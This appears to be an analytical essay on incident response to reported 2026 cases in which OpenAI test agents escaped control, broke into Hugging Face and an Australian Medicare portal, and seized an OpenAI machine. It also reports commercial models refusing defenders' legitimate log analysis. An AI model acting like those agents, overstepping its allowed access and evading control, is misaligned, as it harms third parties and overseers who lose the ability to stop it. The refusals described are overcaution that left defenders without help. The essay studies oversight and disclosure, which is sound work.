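The 19 July alert came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday, San Francisco time. By 7:43, agents were reading stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud, and by 8:59 they had full control of one of its machines. Responders began stopping the test at 10:37. OpenAI does not say when a person first read the alert, so we can't tell how much of the five and a half hours went to detection, recognition or decision. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on a weekend. OpenAI does not attribute any delay to this, but a weekday drill would not have tested weekend cover.

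OpenAI has since adopted a pre-agreed trigger for pausing activity. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If staff had followed this timetable on 19 July, the test would have stopped by 6:03, before the agents reached the secrets. On 27 June, responders knew the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause it if that alert had counted as severe. A paging drill could measure whether people will meet the deadline at five on a Sunday morning.

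Shutting down the model took longer. On 25 July, six days after the alert, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family, although staff had reported on 23 July that all of that family's workloads were off. The company is now building tools to find and halt tests across its systems. An operational drill in which engineers had to switch off every copy of one model would probably have shown that they needed such tools.

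### The victim's response

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's staff and AI agents with stopping the activity on their own systems. OpenAI's later technical report dates the end of the intrusion to 13 July. Hugging Face's early public account doesn't give the hour it noticed the attack. Published accounts also differ on how long the attack lasted. Fortune (2026) dates its start to 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first compromise of live systems to 11 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its figure for the campaign's length.

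The defenders' actions may only partly explain why the incident ended. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had finished by the morning of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that activity then fell sharply.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two problems that practice could have revealed. The intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day. Its staff also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves, and finished in hours work that would normally take days. A drill with realistic logs would have exposed the refusals, whereas a tabletop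 discussion would have moved on after someone said "we'll use AI to analyse the logs".

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored. It might have done so sooner if it had routinely searched its own logs whenever anyone reported an attack by AI agents. Exercises will teach that habit only if some scenarios make the company the source of the attack. None of the three scenarios in Anthropic's 2025 policy did so.

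Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. These first notifications show little sign of reluctance to disclose. But OpenAI's first statement did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July, and it did not publish the full timeline until 36 days later. Its investigation was still under way, which is enough to explain at least some of the delay.

### Medicare: 83 days before an email

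Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent had been researching medical spending for an internal test.

| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | At most 54 days |
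| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 35.5 hours |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 4 days |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 5 days |

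The email came 83 days after the breach, counted in Australian time. News reports usually say 84 because they combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It told the government it had spotted the activity in August, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, so it knew for 29 to 40 days before it sent the email. Before that, OpenAI had failed to detect the breach for at least six weeks. Australia's security agencies had missed it too, and an inquiry would also ask why, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

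The cause of the next delay is harder to establish. OpenAI attributes it to "validating and investigating the facts". This is plausible for a minor breach found among billions of runs, but the delay was far longer than the single day between the alert of 19 July and the call to Hugging Face. Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the company's protocols were not good enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That points to a poor process but doesn't rule out reluctance, because outsiders can't tell from a long wait whether staff are checking facts, arguing about who should make the call or hoping to avoid it.

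The email went to an inbox for public reports of security flaws, which attracts hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. Practice could have improved this step at both organisations. OpenAI could have rehearsed reaching an official in a foreign government by phone, and Services Australia could have sent its own inbox an urgent message and timed the reply.

Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact because the agent had seen no patient records. Its cybersecurity chief, Garrett McDonald, told a minister's adviser on 19 September that he had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. That order was reasonable for an ordinary breach. But the severity rating measured damage to data, while the prime minister cared that an AI agent had broken into a government system for the first time. A short exercise in classifying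 incidents might have shown that the rating did not cover this concern.

Even so, Services Australia could not have shortened the total time much by working faster. About 88.5 days passed between the break-in and the closure of the portal, and the agency accounted for fewer than six of them. Halving the agency's time would have cut the total by about 3%.

### Allegations about motive

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as calling the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the delays are an example of institutional bias. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

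According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Staff who missed a sign need better monitoring or training, but staff who understood it and carried on may have been under pressure to finish the test. The decision of 27 June is the best place to look for such pressure. Messages from that day might show whether anyone mentioned a deadline or a planned release, but the 22 days that followed can't.

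The Australian documents contain slightly more direct evidence about the government's approach to disclosure, because they record a stated intention and not just a gap between two dates. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. This suggests he wanted to control the announcement, but it doesn't show that he wanted to suppress it, and his team was still checking the logs.

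### What the law requires

Reporting deadlines for AI developers have recently tightened, but the laws and codes that set them differ on when the reporting period begins and what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
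| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it |

The two-day and 15-day limits come from the code. Fortune (2026) attributes them to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which only requires companies to report "without undue delay".

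If OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach on 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But SB 53 might not have applied, because most of its definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. Reports under these rules go to the regulator, so OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table without telling Services Australia.

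It is unclear whether or when OpenAI reported either breach to the EU's AI Office. In September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about another case, in which agents had hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

All three clocks start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so the weeks when nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach would not have counted. A developer that monitors its agents poorly is also less likely to start the clock. The rule for American nuclear plants is stricter, because their clock starts when the reading is available, even if nobody has noticed it.

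None of the three rules expressly requires a company to rehearse its response to an incident. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they don't have to show that the procedure works.

Australia plans to set its own reporting deadline but has not yet decided how long it will be. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce the incentive to keep quiet.

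### Would drills have helped?

OpenAI's accounts of its response mention no earlier drills, and its plans for improving incident response do not include any. OpenAI lowered the priority of drills 15 months before the attack, but it may still have held some, and nobody has shown that the change affected what staff did in June or July. Wijk and colleagues do not mention drills either, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response.

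The Australian record is no more informative. IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes a 2024 audit in which the country's national auditor judged the design of Services Australia's incident procedures only "partly effective". The auditor criticised a different agency, the financial crime watchdog AUSTRAC, for lacking a process to test such procedures.

Nobody can measure the effect of practice from these cases without knowing what each company had practised. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but it was watching live systems that customers depended on, while OpenAI's agents were in a research environment with patchier monitoring. That difference could explain the whole gap even if both companies had practised equally.

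Both cases also involve the same developer in the same summer. As with the Manchester bombing, outsiders examined them only because something had gone wrong. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts on-call staff had correctly dismissed.

A larger set of cases may already exist. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI published the times of the first log entry, first human response and shutdown for each case, outsiders could see which stage was usually slowest and whether the new 30-minute rule had changed anything.

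Measuring the effect of drills would take an experiment. OpenAI could run unannounced paging drills for a randomly chosen half of its duty teams, then compare how the two halves handled real alerts. Suppose each half then faced 40 serious alerts, and the drilled teams paused the activity within an hour in 60% of cases, compared with 30% for the others. That 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so OpenAI could conclude that the drills had probably helped, but not by how much. It would also have to count how often each half paused a harmless run.
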